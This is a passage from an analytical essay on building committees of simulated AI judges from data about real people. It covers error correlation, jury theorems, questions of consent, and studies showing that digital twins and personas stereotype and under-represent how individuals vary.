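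The mixture does better than Ruth's record in both cases, but it gives her record only a fifth of the weight in the first population and about 70% in the second. To choose the weight, the designer has to know s and t separately, but the spread of inferred values shows only their sum. The designer can estimate s by inferring each person's value twice, from separate records, and measuring how much the results disagree. This would miss any misreading that recurs in both records, such as always taking one woman's frown of concentration for dislike, and would count that error as a real difference.

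These figures are also averages over the population, and people with unusual values do worse. If Ruth's true value is 3 points from the mean in the first population, the best mixture has a mean squared error of 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 9 = 5.92, and she would be better off with an estimate from her record alone.

Ratings of jokes show the same pattern. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, used 14,000 people's ratings of the same 100 jokes to test how well others' ratings predicted which of two jokes a person would find funnier. The average rating predicted more than 70% of choices correctly for people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than chance for people whose tastes ran against the majority's. Tastes varied widely, and the correlation between two people's ratings averaged only 0.11.

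In *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, Johannes Müller-Trede and three co-authors propose that how much a person gains from a crowd's opinions depends on the crowd's diversity, how similar its tastes are to the person's, and how well people discriminate between the things they judge. They found support for this in two laboratory studies of music and short films. According to IESE Insight's *Taste Test*, a business school's summary of the work, 10 to 15 opinions may be enough if the group balances similarity and diversity well.

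### Choosing and weighting the judges

If the target is Ruth, the obvious choice is to use people like her, which reduces t, but they are hard to identify. In the joke data, weighting everyone by similarity beat the plain average only after the person had rated about 15 jokes. With five ratings, broad averaging worked best for more than four fifths of people, and with 75 it worked best for only a tenth. Copying the single most similar person was almost never the best strategy. A system with little data on Ruth should therefore begin with a broad group and narrow it as it learns about her. The narrowing could be slow, because observing 15 of her months would take more than a year, while 15 joke ratings can be collected in a few minutes.

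Demographic traits are a common substitute for measured similarity. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes a proposed patient preference predictor that would use surveys to link treatment choices with traits such as age, religion and education, then predict what an incapacitated patient would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to train a language model on the patient's own writing and records instead. Two critics, Starke and Jox, fear that such a model could fall back on the most common view in its original training data. In the terms used above, the model would be a mixture whose weight w nobody had chosen. Earp and colleagues reply that the weight depends on technical choices in training, and that only experiments can settle how well the model works.

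*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this can happen. On its platform, AI agents deliberate for absent users. Opinions that agents wrote from stored memories of their users had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the agents' 54 opinions began with the same phrase. However, the comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and users who sat for an interview may have differed from the rest.

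If the target is a population, similarity to Ruth no longer matters, and the designer has to decide who belongs to it. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, with other people speaking for small children and animals. Since the designer usually can't ask everyone, they suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect or appoint representatives. To simulate this, they would train a model to predict a person's rating from their characteristics, then apply it to a set of characteristics that matches the population.

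Equal weights are the democratic default, but Conitzer and colleagues mention two reasons to depart from them. Some judges have more experience, and some have influenced one another, so their verdicts are not fully independent. The case for giving experience extra weight is strongest under the reflective target, since a judge who has lived through such a month may already know what the others would learn. Under the population target, the extra weight would misrepresent what people now think. Equal weights also offer less protection in a simulation than in an election, because a designer can add fifty more judges of one kind with almost no effort. Preventing this requires a rule, fixed in advance, for how many judges each group receives.

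### Authority and consent

An accurate verdict does not by itself have authority. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Better prediction helps answer the factual question but does not help establish the moral claim.

Modelled verdicts have the most to offer people who would otherwise have no say. An unconscious patient can't state their wishes, and relatives often predict them badly. Earp and colleagues cite an early prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate, at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. In politics, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) observes that voters have to choose between parties' bundles of policies, and suggests that software agents could let them express a view on each policy without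 having to study them all.

The main objection is that predicting a person's answer does not make them a participant in the decision. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical patient, Diego, whose clinic tests treatments on a model of his mind before trying them on him. Diego may have agreed to the use of his medical data without realising that this included simulating his responses to treatment. If he says that involving his family would hurt him and the model predicts otherwise, his therapist may treat his disagreement as a symptom rather than as a reason to correct the model. Bonagiri and colleagues would require separate permission for collecting data, modelling the person, running simulations and acting on the results, as well as a way to dispute or retire the model. They accept simulated publics as a supplement to real participation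 but not as a replacement.

Diego's complaint would stand even if the clinic's model were perfect, but other objections depend more on the quality of today's models, and better models might overcome them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models of particular people captured them only slightly better than models with no personal information, which undermines any claim that such a model speaks for an individual. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) argues from its results that simulated participants should not stand in for a public in policy decisions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) holds that simulated democratic deliberation differs from the real thing "not in fidelity but in kind", because language models neither begin with people's diversity of perspective nor develop it.

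Consent can answer much of that complaint if people can also correct how a model represents them. Habermolt's users can edit or withdraw any opinion their agent submits, and they get a weekly email about the action most likely to misrepresent them. This is better than a simulation that its subjects never see, although users may not know about most of the deliberations their agents join. People's acceptance of a decision is weaker evidence of its legitimacy than this kind of consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment in which all 181 participants saw decisions go against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display combining predicted support for policies with participants' own accounts of their experiences rated the process as more legitimate. A persuasive display might have the same effect even if the predictions were wrong.

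How much consent a committee needs from the people it models therefore depends partly on what it is used to infer. If the system models strangers only to predict Ruth, their verdicts are evidence about her, much like survey data, and the strangers mainly need a say in how their data is used and how the models are made. If it uses the same models to decide what the public wants, it is casting votes in their names, and they have a much stronger claim to see and change those votes. Ruth can speak for herself, so the committee's verdict on her month should be advice she can refuse. It has no authority to book the parties for her, even if it is right that she would enjoy them.

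## When averaging cancels errors and when it does not

Once a designer has chosen a target verdict, we can ask how much closer the committee gets to it as judges are added. The oldest answer is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether Ruth would call her month of parties a good one after living through it.

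Suppose each of five judges has a 70% chance of answering correctly, and they err independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are right, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five judges are right, and the coefficients 10 and 5 count the ways of picking which ones. Eleven such judges produce a correct majority 92% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the jury grows. This improvement requires competence: each judge must be right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and larger juries do worse. The improvement also requires independence, which is harder to satisfy.

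### What independence requires

Judges are independent if, once you know the correct answer, one judge's vote doesn't help you predict another's. Competent judges can meet this condition and still tend to agree, because each tends to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show how easily this condition fails. If you know that a defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors vote to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

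Their model therefore puts the evidence between the truth and the votes. With probability q the evidence points the right way, in the sense that an ideal reader of it would reach the correct answer. Each juror then reads the evidence as the ideal reader would with probability p, independently of the others. If M is the chance that most jurors agree with the ideal reader, the chance of a correct verdict is

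qM + (1 − q)(1 − M)

As more jurors are added, M approaches 1 and the chance of a correct verdict approaches q. If q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, a single judge is right 74% of the time. Condorcet's calculation would give five such judges an 89% chance of a correct verdict, but their chance is only 79%, and adding more judges can't raise it above 80%. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors would be wrong one time in five. For Ruth's committee, the shared evidence is the record of her reactions, so q is the chance that this record points to the right answer.

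Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Independent Opinions?*, extend the point to anything that influences several judges at once, such as sunny weather that might make a whole jury lenient. If we hold fixed the truth and every common cause, the votes are independent, provided that the judges don't influence each other and their opinions don't help bring about the fact in question. But judges are then more likely to be wrong than right on some hard problems, where the evidence or the circumstances mislead most people. If judges are right with probability p > 1/2 on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, then as the number of judges grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy.

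Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that larger crowds can do worse if judges' accuracy on hard problems differs from 1 − p, where p is their accuracy on easy ones. Suppose 60% of problems are easy, and judges are right 90% of the time on those and 45% of the time on the rest. One judge is right on 72% of all problems and five judges on 76%, but a committee of 101 is right on only 66%, and the figure falls towards 60% as more join. On hard problems each judge is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but the majority in a very large committee is almost always wrong. In a later handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) call the infallibility of huge groups an artefact of unjustified premises, but defend the claim that larger groups are more reliable. That claim seems right for many juries, but it too depends on how accurate judges are on hard problems.

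### How much correlation a majority can tolerate

A majority vote can still be reliable when a common cause makes every judge less accurate, as long as their accuracy stays above one half. Suppose sunshine lowers every judge's accuracy from 80% to 60%. Their errors are now correlated, because they all err more on sunny days, but a large enough committee is still nearly always right, even on those days. If sunshine lowers their accuracy to 40%, a large committee is wrong on nearly every sunny day.

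Earlier work on correlated votes was fairly optimistic. Krishna Ladha's 1992 study considered jurors whose votes depend on a few dominant schools of thought. According to Dietrich and List, models of this kind keep Condorcet's conclusion so long as the votes are not too highly correlated, and correlation mostly slows the approach to certainty. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves more generally that a suitable voting rule converges on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters (their correlation multiplied by the size of their variation) becomes small as the population grows. That may hold in a large country, where most voters are strangers who read different newspapers. It is much less plausible for simulated judges that run on one language model, because adding more judges does not reduce how much any two of them have in common.

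Even an accurate figure for the correlation isn't enough to predict how accurate a majority will be, because the pattern of agreement matters as well as its strength. Kaniovski (2008) proves two theorems about juries of equally competent members. In one, positive correlation lowers the jury's accuracy, and enlarging the jury can hurt up to a certain size before it begins to help. The other describes a family of cases in which correlation makes no difference to accuracy.

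### The average of correlated judges

Averages of numerical ratings are simpler to analyse. Let n judges rate an outcome, and call the gap between a judge's rating and the target verdict that judge's error. Four quantities then determine how accurate the average is:

- n is the number of judges.
- b is the constant bias, the average error over many cases, which is the same for every judge here.
- v is the error variance, the average squared distance of a judge's error from b.
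- r is the error correlation between two judges, which runs from −1 to 1. If pairs of judges differ, r is the average over all pairs.

To find the variance of the committee's error, add up the n individual errors. Their sum has a variance of nv from the judges taken singly, plus rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by n to get an average divides its variance by n²:

[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

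The second part shrinks as judges join, but the first part, vr, stays. The constant bias stays too, because the average of n numbers that are all too high by b is also too high by b. The committee's mean squared error is therefore

b² + v(r + (1 − r)/n)

The effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges whose average would have the same variance. Setting v divided by that number equal to the variance above gives

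n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is positive, this cannot exceed 1/r. The following table uses v = 1 and b = 0.5, so a single judge typically misses by about 1.1 points.

| Judges | Mean squared error, r = 0.4 | Effective number, r = 0.4 | Mean squared error, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.67 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 2.46 | 0.26 |
| No limit | 0.65 | 2.50 | 0.25 |

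With a correlation of 0.4, averaging ten judges reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones, and averaging a million is equivalent to averaging two and a half. Averaging can remove only the part of the error equal to v(1 − r), here 0.6. Whatever the correlation, n judges remove a share 1 − 1/n of that part, so three judges remove two thirds and ten remove nine tenths. Beyond ten judges, the designer does better to reduce the correlation r or the bias b. Going from ten judges to an unlimited number lowers the error by 0.06, whereas halving the correlation lowers it by 0.18 for ten judges, and eliminating the bias lowers it by 0.25.

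Negatively correlated errors would be better still. If two judges' errors are always equal and opposite, their correlation is r = −1 and the variance of their average is zero. But the average correlation among n judges cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), so in a large committee it can be only slightly negative. If two judges both err in the opposite direction from a third, they err in the same direction as each other.

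Calculations for groups of AI judges often set the correlation r to zero. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a language model to imitate people by having a judge model explain in words what was wrong with each attempt. They acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees about reducing variance assume uncorrelated judges, which they call an idealisation, and that averaging a jury's judgements does not remove biases its members share. With r = 0, averaging five judges cuts the variance to 0.2 of a single judge's, but with r = 0.4 it cuts it only to 0.52. In their experiments, GPT-5-nano was the judge for most tasks, and a jury made of copies of it would be unlikely to be independent.

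### Bias that a correlation does not detect

A committee can pass a test of independence and still err in the same direction every time, because calculating a correlation involves subtracting each judge's average error, which removes any constant offset. Suppose two judges rate Ruth's life over four months. One overrates the months by 3, 1, 3 and 1 points, and the other by 3, 3, 1 and 1. Each judge is 2 points too high on average. Around that average, their errors are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1, +1, −1, −1, which have a correlation of zero, so by the formula they are two fully independent judges. Yet the average of their ratings is too high every month, by 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. Its mean squared error is 4.5, only slightly better than the 5 of either judge alone.

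Bias can also come from a minority of judges. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, studied panels of language models that grade chatbot answers, and point out that the errors of such judges often don't resemble random noise. A judge may give nearly everything top marks, or return a reply that the software can't read and records as zeros. On one set of multilingual prompts, 33% of the replies from the smallest of their 13 models were unreadable, although the average across the models was 3.4%. If a tenth of the judges return 0 and the rest average 8, the committee's rating is 7.2, however many judges it has. Acharya and colleagues prove that this kind of bias has no upper limit when a failing judge can return any number. A scale from 0 to 10 limits the bias. Their control experiment supports ordinary averaging when the errors are random noise centred on the truth.

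Disagreement within a committee looks like evidence of health, and an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem makes clear what it is evidence of. The social scientist Scott Page popularised the theorem. Let θ be the target verdict, sᵢ the verdict of judge i, and c the average verdict. Then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The committee's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the variance of their verdicts around their own average. Suppose Ruth would rate the month at 6, and four judges give 8, 5, 9 and 6. Their average is 7, so the committee's squared error is 1. The members' squared errors average 3.5, and their diversity is 2.5.

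The theorem holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the judges are independent or competent, so it doesn't guarantee that a committee will be accurate. If Ruth would really rate the month at 4, the same four verdicts still have a diversity of 2.5, but the committee is now 3 points too high. Adding diversity can even increase the committee's error. If the true rating is 6 again and a judge who says 10 replaces the one who said 6, diversity rises from 2.5 to 3.5, but the committee's squared error rises from 1 to 4, because the change increases the average individual squared error by more than it increases diversity.

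The theorem also fits the variance formula. Over many cases, the average diversity of a committee is v(1 − r)(1 − 1/n), which is exactly the amount by which averaging reduces a single judge's mean squared error. With ten judges and the figures in the table, averaging reduces the error by 0.54, from 1.25 to 0.71. A designer can calculate this reduction from the verdicts alone, but finding the remaining 0.71 requires some knowledge of what Ruth would actually say.

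### Where a simulated judge's errors come from

In a committee built from a language model, the correlation r depends largely on how the designer constructs the judges. Four sources of error matter most: the data about the modelled person may be thin or unrepresentative, the underlying model may generalize wrongly about people (for example, by treating frowning as a sign of dislike), the prompt's wording may bias the answer, and the model's replies vary at random between runs. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, the random variation is a private cause, like a juror's bad night, while a prompt that every judge receives is a common cause, like the weather.

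Let V_D, V_M, V_P and V_S be the error variances that come from the data, the model, the prompt and random sampling, and suppose that the four are unrelated. If n judges represent different people, share one model and one prompt, and each give k replies, the variance of the committee's average is

V_M + V_P + V_D/n + V_S/(nk)

Averaging over more judges reduces the errors from data and sampling, while averaging more replies from each judge reduces only the sampling error. Neither reduces the errors from the model and the prompt. All four sources can also contribute to a constant bias, which neither method reduces.

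If the variance of 1 in the earlier table is made up of 0.3 from the model, 0.1 from the prompt, 0.35 from the data and 0.25 from sampling, the shared part (model plus prompt) is 0.4, which gives the correlation of 0.4 used there. The table below leaves out constant bias, which is the same in every row.

| Committee | Replies needed | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one reply | 1 | 1.00 |
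| One judge, ten replies | 10 | 0.78 |
| Ten judges, one reply each | 10 | 0.46 |
| Ten judges, ten replies each | 100 | 0.44 |
| Ten judges with different prompts, one reply each | 10 | 0.37 |

Ten replies to ten differently worded prompts give a more accurate average than a hundred replies to the same prompt. Varying the wording is therefore an easy improvement, provided that the wordings don't all bias the answers in the same direction. The gain in the last row also depends on how much of the variation in answers comes from wording, and would be small for a model whose answers hardly change with it.

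Dividing V_D by n is correct only if each judge has its own data. If all ten judges are models of Ruth built from the same record, including any effect of her headache, averaging does not reduce V_D. Their average is then in effect an average of ten replies from one judge, with a variance of 0.78. Records of ten different people have flaws of their own, but they also share some. For example, if every participant fills in the same questionnaire in the week before Christmas, the season may affect all their answers in the same way.

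Averaging reduces errors from the model only if the designer uses several models, and only to the extent that those models err differently. Retraining one model is unlikely to be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), a study of AI judges that grade answers, reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

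Taking more replies from each judge makes the committee slightly more accurate but lowers the ceiling on its effective number of judges. With very many replies, sampling error disappears and each judge's variance falls from 1 to 0.75. The shared part is still 0.4, so the correlation between judges rises to 0.53 and the ceiling falls from 2.5 to 1.9. This happens because the effective number compares a committee with its own members, and the members have improved. Making every judge noisier would raise the effective number without making the committee more accurate.

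### Models that have already averaged people

The comparison with human crowds can mislead for a similar reason. Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model trained to predict what people say can be more accurate than the people it learned from. The first of his five reasons is that people's answers are noisy. In his formal model, people report their answers with independent random errors, and a computer that sees enough answers to each question learns the average answer, in which these errors cancel. By Page's identity, the squared error of this average is no greater than the average squared error of the people.

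Cunningham is not writing about committees, but his argument suggests that designers should expect less from averaging simulated judges than from averaging people. Averaging a crowd of people with v = 1 and r = 0.4 can remove up to 0.6 of that variance. A model that has learned the crowd's average answer has already removed most of that 0.6, so its first reply may be about as good as the whole crowd's verdict, and further replies have little noise left to cancel. A committee may therefore be well built even if it barely improves on one simulated judge, and designers shouldn't use results from human crowds to predict the gain.

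Averaging can still remove some error. A judge that imitates a particular person is supposed to depart from the average, and the model can get that departure wrong in a different way for each person. Sampling also reintroduces random variation into the replies. Averaging many replies from one judge mostly removes this variation, leaving the prediction the model had learned.

Training does not remove errors that people share. In Cunningham's model, a computer that learns from one person's complete record gives exactly that person's answers, including the wrong ones. He also observes that a language model tends to answer like the people who write about a subject, so it discusses water like a hydrologist and astrology like an astrologer. This works well when the people who write most about a subject also know most about it, but badly on subjects where they don't, such as conspiracy theories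 (Cunningham's example). Evenings alone could be another such subject, if lonely people write about them more than contented people do. A model trained on that writing would tend to underrate Ruth's quiet evenings, and so would every judge built on it.

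## Building simulated judges from data about real people

A language model given no information about Ruth can still rate her month of parties, but it will give about the same rating as it would for anyone else. To make a simulated judge, a designer has to add information about a particular person, and the methods differ mainly in how much information they need. Suppose the judge is a model of Ruth herself, and that she would rate the month 4 out of 10 after living through it, because she would miss her empty evenings and wish she had taken the project.

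### Five ways to build a judge

A demographic persona needs the least data. The designer tells the model to answer as, for example, a 36-year-old woman with a degree and moderate politics who lives in a large city. Nothing in this description is about parties or solitude, so the model relies on what it has learned about such women in general. It might return 7, and would return about the same number for every other woman who fits the description.

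A narrative persona is a short paragraph about the person, preferably in her own words. Ruth might write that she works hard, loves her sister and has a wide circle of friends. People tend to leave out what seems ordinary to them, so she may not mention her evenings alone. Including her friends but not those evenings could raise the verdict to 8.

A digital twin can draw on far more information. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic choices. The model receives all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and then a new question. If Ruth's answers suggest that crowds tire her, her twin might return 6.

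In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built their judges from interviews. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues, choosing follow-up questions as it went. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, and the model received a participant's whole transcript whenever it answered as that participant. In two hours Ruth might mention a winter when she never had an evening to herself, and how badly it ended, and a judge with this in its prompt could return 5.

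Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt, by training it further on many people's recorded answers so that it learns how descriptions of people relate to their answers. For Ruth's case, the designer would need data from people who had lived through months like hers and rated those months. If the data showed that people often swear at a project and later call it the best part of their year, the model could learn to stop treating a frown as a sign of dislike. A model that was only prompted would probably keep making that inference unless something in Ruth's own data contradicted it.

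### What normalized accuracy measures

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. After the interview, participants answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in experiments, and they repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The repetition matters because people are inconsistent, and nobody can expect a model to match answers that the person would not give again. The main measure of success allows for this:

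normalized accuracy = share of answers the model matches / share the person matches two weeks later

The interview agents matched 68.85% of participants' answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when they took the survey again, so the agents' normalized accuracy, the ratio of the two percentages, was 0.85. Agents based on demographic information scored 0.71, and agents based on paragraphs that participants had written about themselves scored 0.70.

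A score of 0.85 is easy to misread as 85% correct, and methods that use no information about the person can also score high. Park and colleagues later revised the paper, replacing GPT-4o with the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. In the revised results, a rule that gives everyone the most common answer to each question is right 59.3% of the time. Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers, so the rule's normalized accuracy would be about 0.75 (59.3/79.5). The last column below instead shows how much of the gap between the rule's accuracy and the participants' own consistency each method closes.

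| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 67% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on both | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

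Demographic facts and self-descriptions were barely more useful than guessing the most common answer, whereas interviews or survey answers closed half the gap. A much shorter interview might do nearly as well, since randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The finding that surveys and interviews perform equally well is less secure. In the 2024 version, interviews clearly beat survey answers, with normalized accuracy of 0.85 against 0.76. There, the researchers hid all of a person's answers in the same category as the question. In the revised version they hid only the questions that the model had to answer, so a twin had access to the person's views on closely related issues. The change of model may also have contributed to the different result. Few surveys include a question like "How was your month of parties?", so the stricter 2024 comparison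 is probably the better guide to Ruth's case.

Richer data did not help with the economic games, in which players decide how much to share with or trust one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompted simulations had errors of 0.27 to 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without capturing what they do when money or reputation is at stake. A judge built from Ruth's interview might predict what she says about parties better than it predicts how many invitations she accepts.

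Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds equity in it. They collected the data before the company existed but made the revisions afterwards.

### Why a much less favourable result can also hold

Peng and colleagues had much weaker results with their twins. They invited the people surveyed for Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and political donations, and asked the twins the same questions. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modelled averaged only 0.20. On a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for demographic personas, 0.734 for the same model with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

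The correlations in the two studies are not comparable, because Park and colleagues compared each person with the matching agent across many questions, while Peng and colleagues compared all the people with all the twins on one question at a time. Suppose Ruth answers three questions with 3, 5 and 9, another woman answers 1, 6 and 8, and a model that uses no information about either woman predicts 2, 5 and 8 for both. Across the questions, its correlation with each woman's answers is above 0.97 because it predicts high answers for the questions that usually get them, even though it predicts no difference between the two women. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' personality results, demographic personas reached a correlation of 0.73, although their average error was no smaller than that from predicting the sample mean for everyone.

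The questions also differed in how closely they resembled the data about each person. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The twins had to apply what was known about someone's personality and reasoning to unfamiliar tasks, which is harder and closer to what Ruth's committee has to do. A better model might narrow the difference, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best configuration reached a correlation of only 0.23.

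The full twins' correlation of 0.20, though low, was higher than the 0.145 that demographic personas reached. Peng and colleagues give an example of how twins can achieve a higher correlation without being more accurate. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas return 3 for both, while the full twins return 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the twins reflect the difference between the two people. If the target is the pair's average, however, the demographic personas make the better committee, because their average of 3 is exactly right and the twins' average of 4 is one point too high.

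Peng and colleagues trace the twins' failures to five distortions. The first is too little individuality. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to the people's own. The second is stereotyping, since the twins' answers were closer still to those of demographic personas. The third is uneven accuracy, as the twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

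The other two distortions concern the content of the answers. The twins' answers showed ideological leanings that their human counterparts did not share, such as more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. The twins were also too rational, and tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. A twin of Ruth might predict that she would skip her third party of the week, when the real Ruth would go and regret it.

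Park and colleagues repeated several of these tests in their revised paper. Demographic personas again agreed more with a simulation that had no personal information (75% of answers) than with the person (61%). When the interview and survey answers were added, agreement was 64% with the generic simulation and 73% with the person. Both results come from the same model, so the extra data must account for the reversal. The extra data did not reduce the simulations' excessive rationality. The test also used familiar survey questions, so it shows that rich data can overcome the lack of individuality, but not that it would have done so in the 19 new studies.

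### Answering for a type of person

A simulated judge given dozens of facts about someone may still answer as the type of person those facts describe, rather than as that individual. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used data on 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave two language models 31 attributes of each respondent: country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and the importance the person gave to 21 values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as that person. The researchers also fitted a regression to the respondents' real answers to estimate the typical answer for each profile.

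| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the person described | | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Share of variation in answers that the 31 attributes predict | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Effective number of dimensions across 15 answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

People with the same profile give many different answers. The models' answers were closer to the typical answer for the profile than real people's were, but predicted little about the individual. The regression used only the same 31 attributes and reached a correlation of 0.44 with the individual respondents, so the models used the information less well than a simple statistical method trained on real answers. The last row means that a simulated person's answers to some questions predict their remaining answers better than a real person's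 do.

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the persona determines the model's answers far more strongly than it determines the person's. The models relied heavily on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. For a question about personal responsibility for climate change, how much the person valued caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% of the predictable variation in people's answers. One of the 21 values is having a good time. If Ruth had said that this was very much like her, a judge would probably give her answer great weight when rating a month of parties, although she might have been thinking of a quiet evening with a book.

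In another experiment, the researchers withheld the three most influential attributes for each question. GPT-5-mini's answers became more uniform on average, and the model relied more on some of the remaining attributes. Nothing in the answers indicated that important information was missing. A simulated judge that isn't told Ruth needs empty evenings may therefore give as definite a verdict as one that is.

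These results come from short personas, a single prompt format and two fairly small models. Suchecki and Florès warn that adding detail to a persona may make its answers more predictable without making them more like the person's. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the kind of detail, since interviews and survey answers did bring their simulations closer to the individuals they modelled.

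Suchecki and Florès cite two other studies from 2026 with results similar to their own. In C. Wang's study of the same European survey, naming the respondent's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the simulations recovered almost nothing about individuals. Shi and Haupt found that the judgments of simulated professional philosophers were too strongly correlated across domains.

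### What a committee loses

Suppose five people would rate the month at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and their simulated judges rate it at 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7. Both sets of ratings average 6, so a designer who compared only the averages would miss that the unhappiest person's simulated rating is 3 points too high and the happiest person's is 3 points too low. A rule that rejects any plan rated below 3 by someone on the committee would protect the unhappiest person if the five people voted themselves, but their judges would never trigger it. Proposals that act only where people agree are especially vulnerable to this error, because the judges appear to agree when the people do not.

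The loss of variation also undermines helping Ruth by giving more weight to people who resemble her. That method works only if the judges differ in the same ways as the people they model. If every judge returns a verdict close to the typical one, changing the weights hardly changes the result.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, found that digital twins' answers about trust in health care varied less than people's. They gave 500 twins from Twin-2K-500 a ten-item questionnaire with five-point answers. The twins' answers had a smaller spread on every item, with standard deviations averaging 0.60, compared with 1.14 for people. Some clustered away from the midpoint of the scale. On whether the health system provides high-quality care, the twins' average distrust was 1.42, close to the minimum of 1, while the human average was 2.64. The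 human answers came from 400 jurors in Philadelphia, in research published in 2004, so some of the difference in averages may reflect the place and the time. Place and time are less convincing explanations for the twins' smaller spread, since it appeared on all ten items.

A method can predict a group's distribution of answers accurately without data on individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026) describes a model built without interviews or individual training records. On new questions from survey series it had seen in training, about 4.5% of its answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% if each group were assumed to answer like its whole country. Such a model could be useful for estimating a population's verdict, but its accuracy on groups is no evidence that a judge built for Ruth would fall in her part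 of the distribution.

The average of the simulated judges can also be inaccurate. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the two models' averages were off by 0.44 and 0.50 of a human standard deviation across the 15 questions, and both were off in the same direction on 12 of them. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of their twins, about 700 per study, was roughly as accurate as the average of ten real people. Much of that error is constant bias, which calibration against real verdicts might reduce.

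### Checks before using a judge

A designer should first ask both the person and the judge the same questions twice. The person's consistency limits how accurate the judge can realistically be. The judge's own consistency shows how much of its verdict is random, but a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. When Suchecki and Florès repeated their questions, GPT-5-mini's answers about interest in politics were the most repeatable, with 92% agreement between runs, because it made almost everyone "quite interested". A fifth of the real respondents were not at all interested, compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones.

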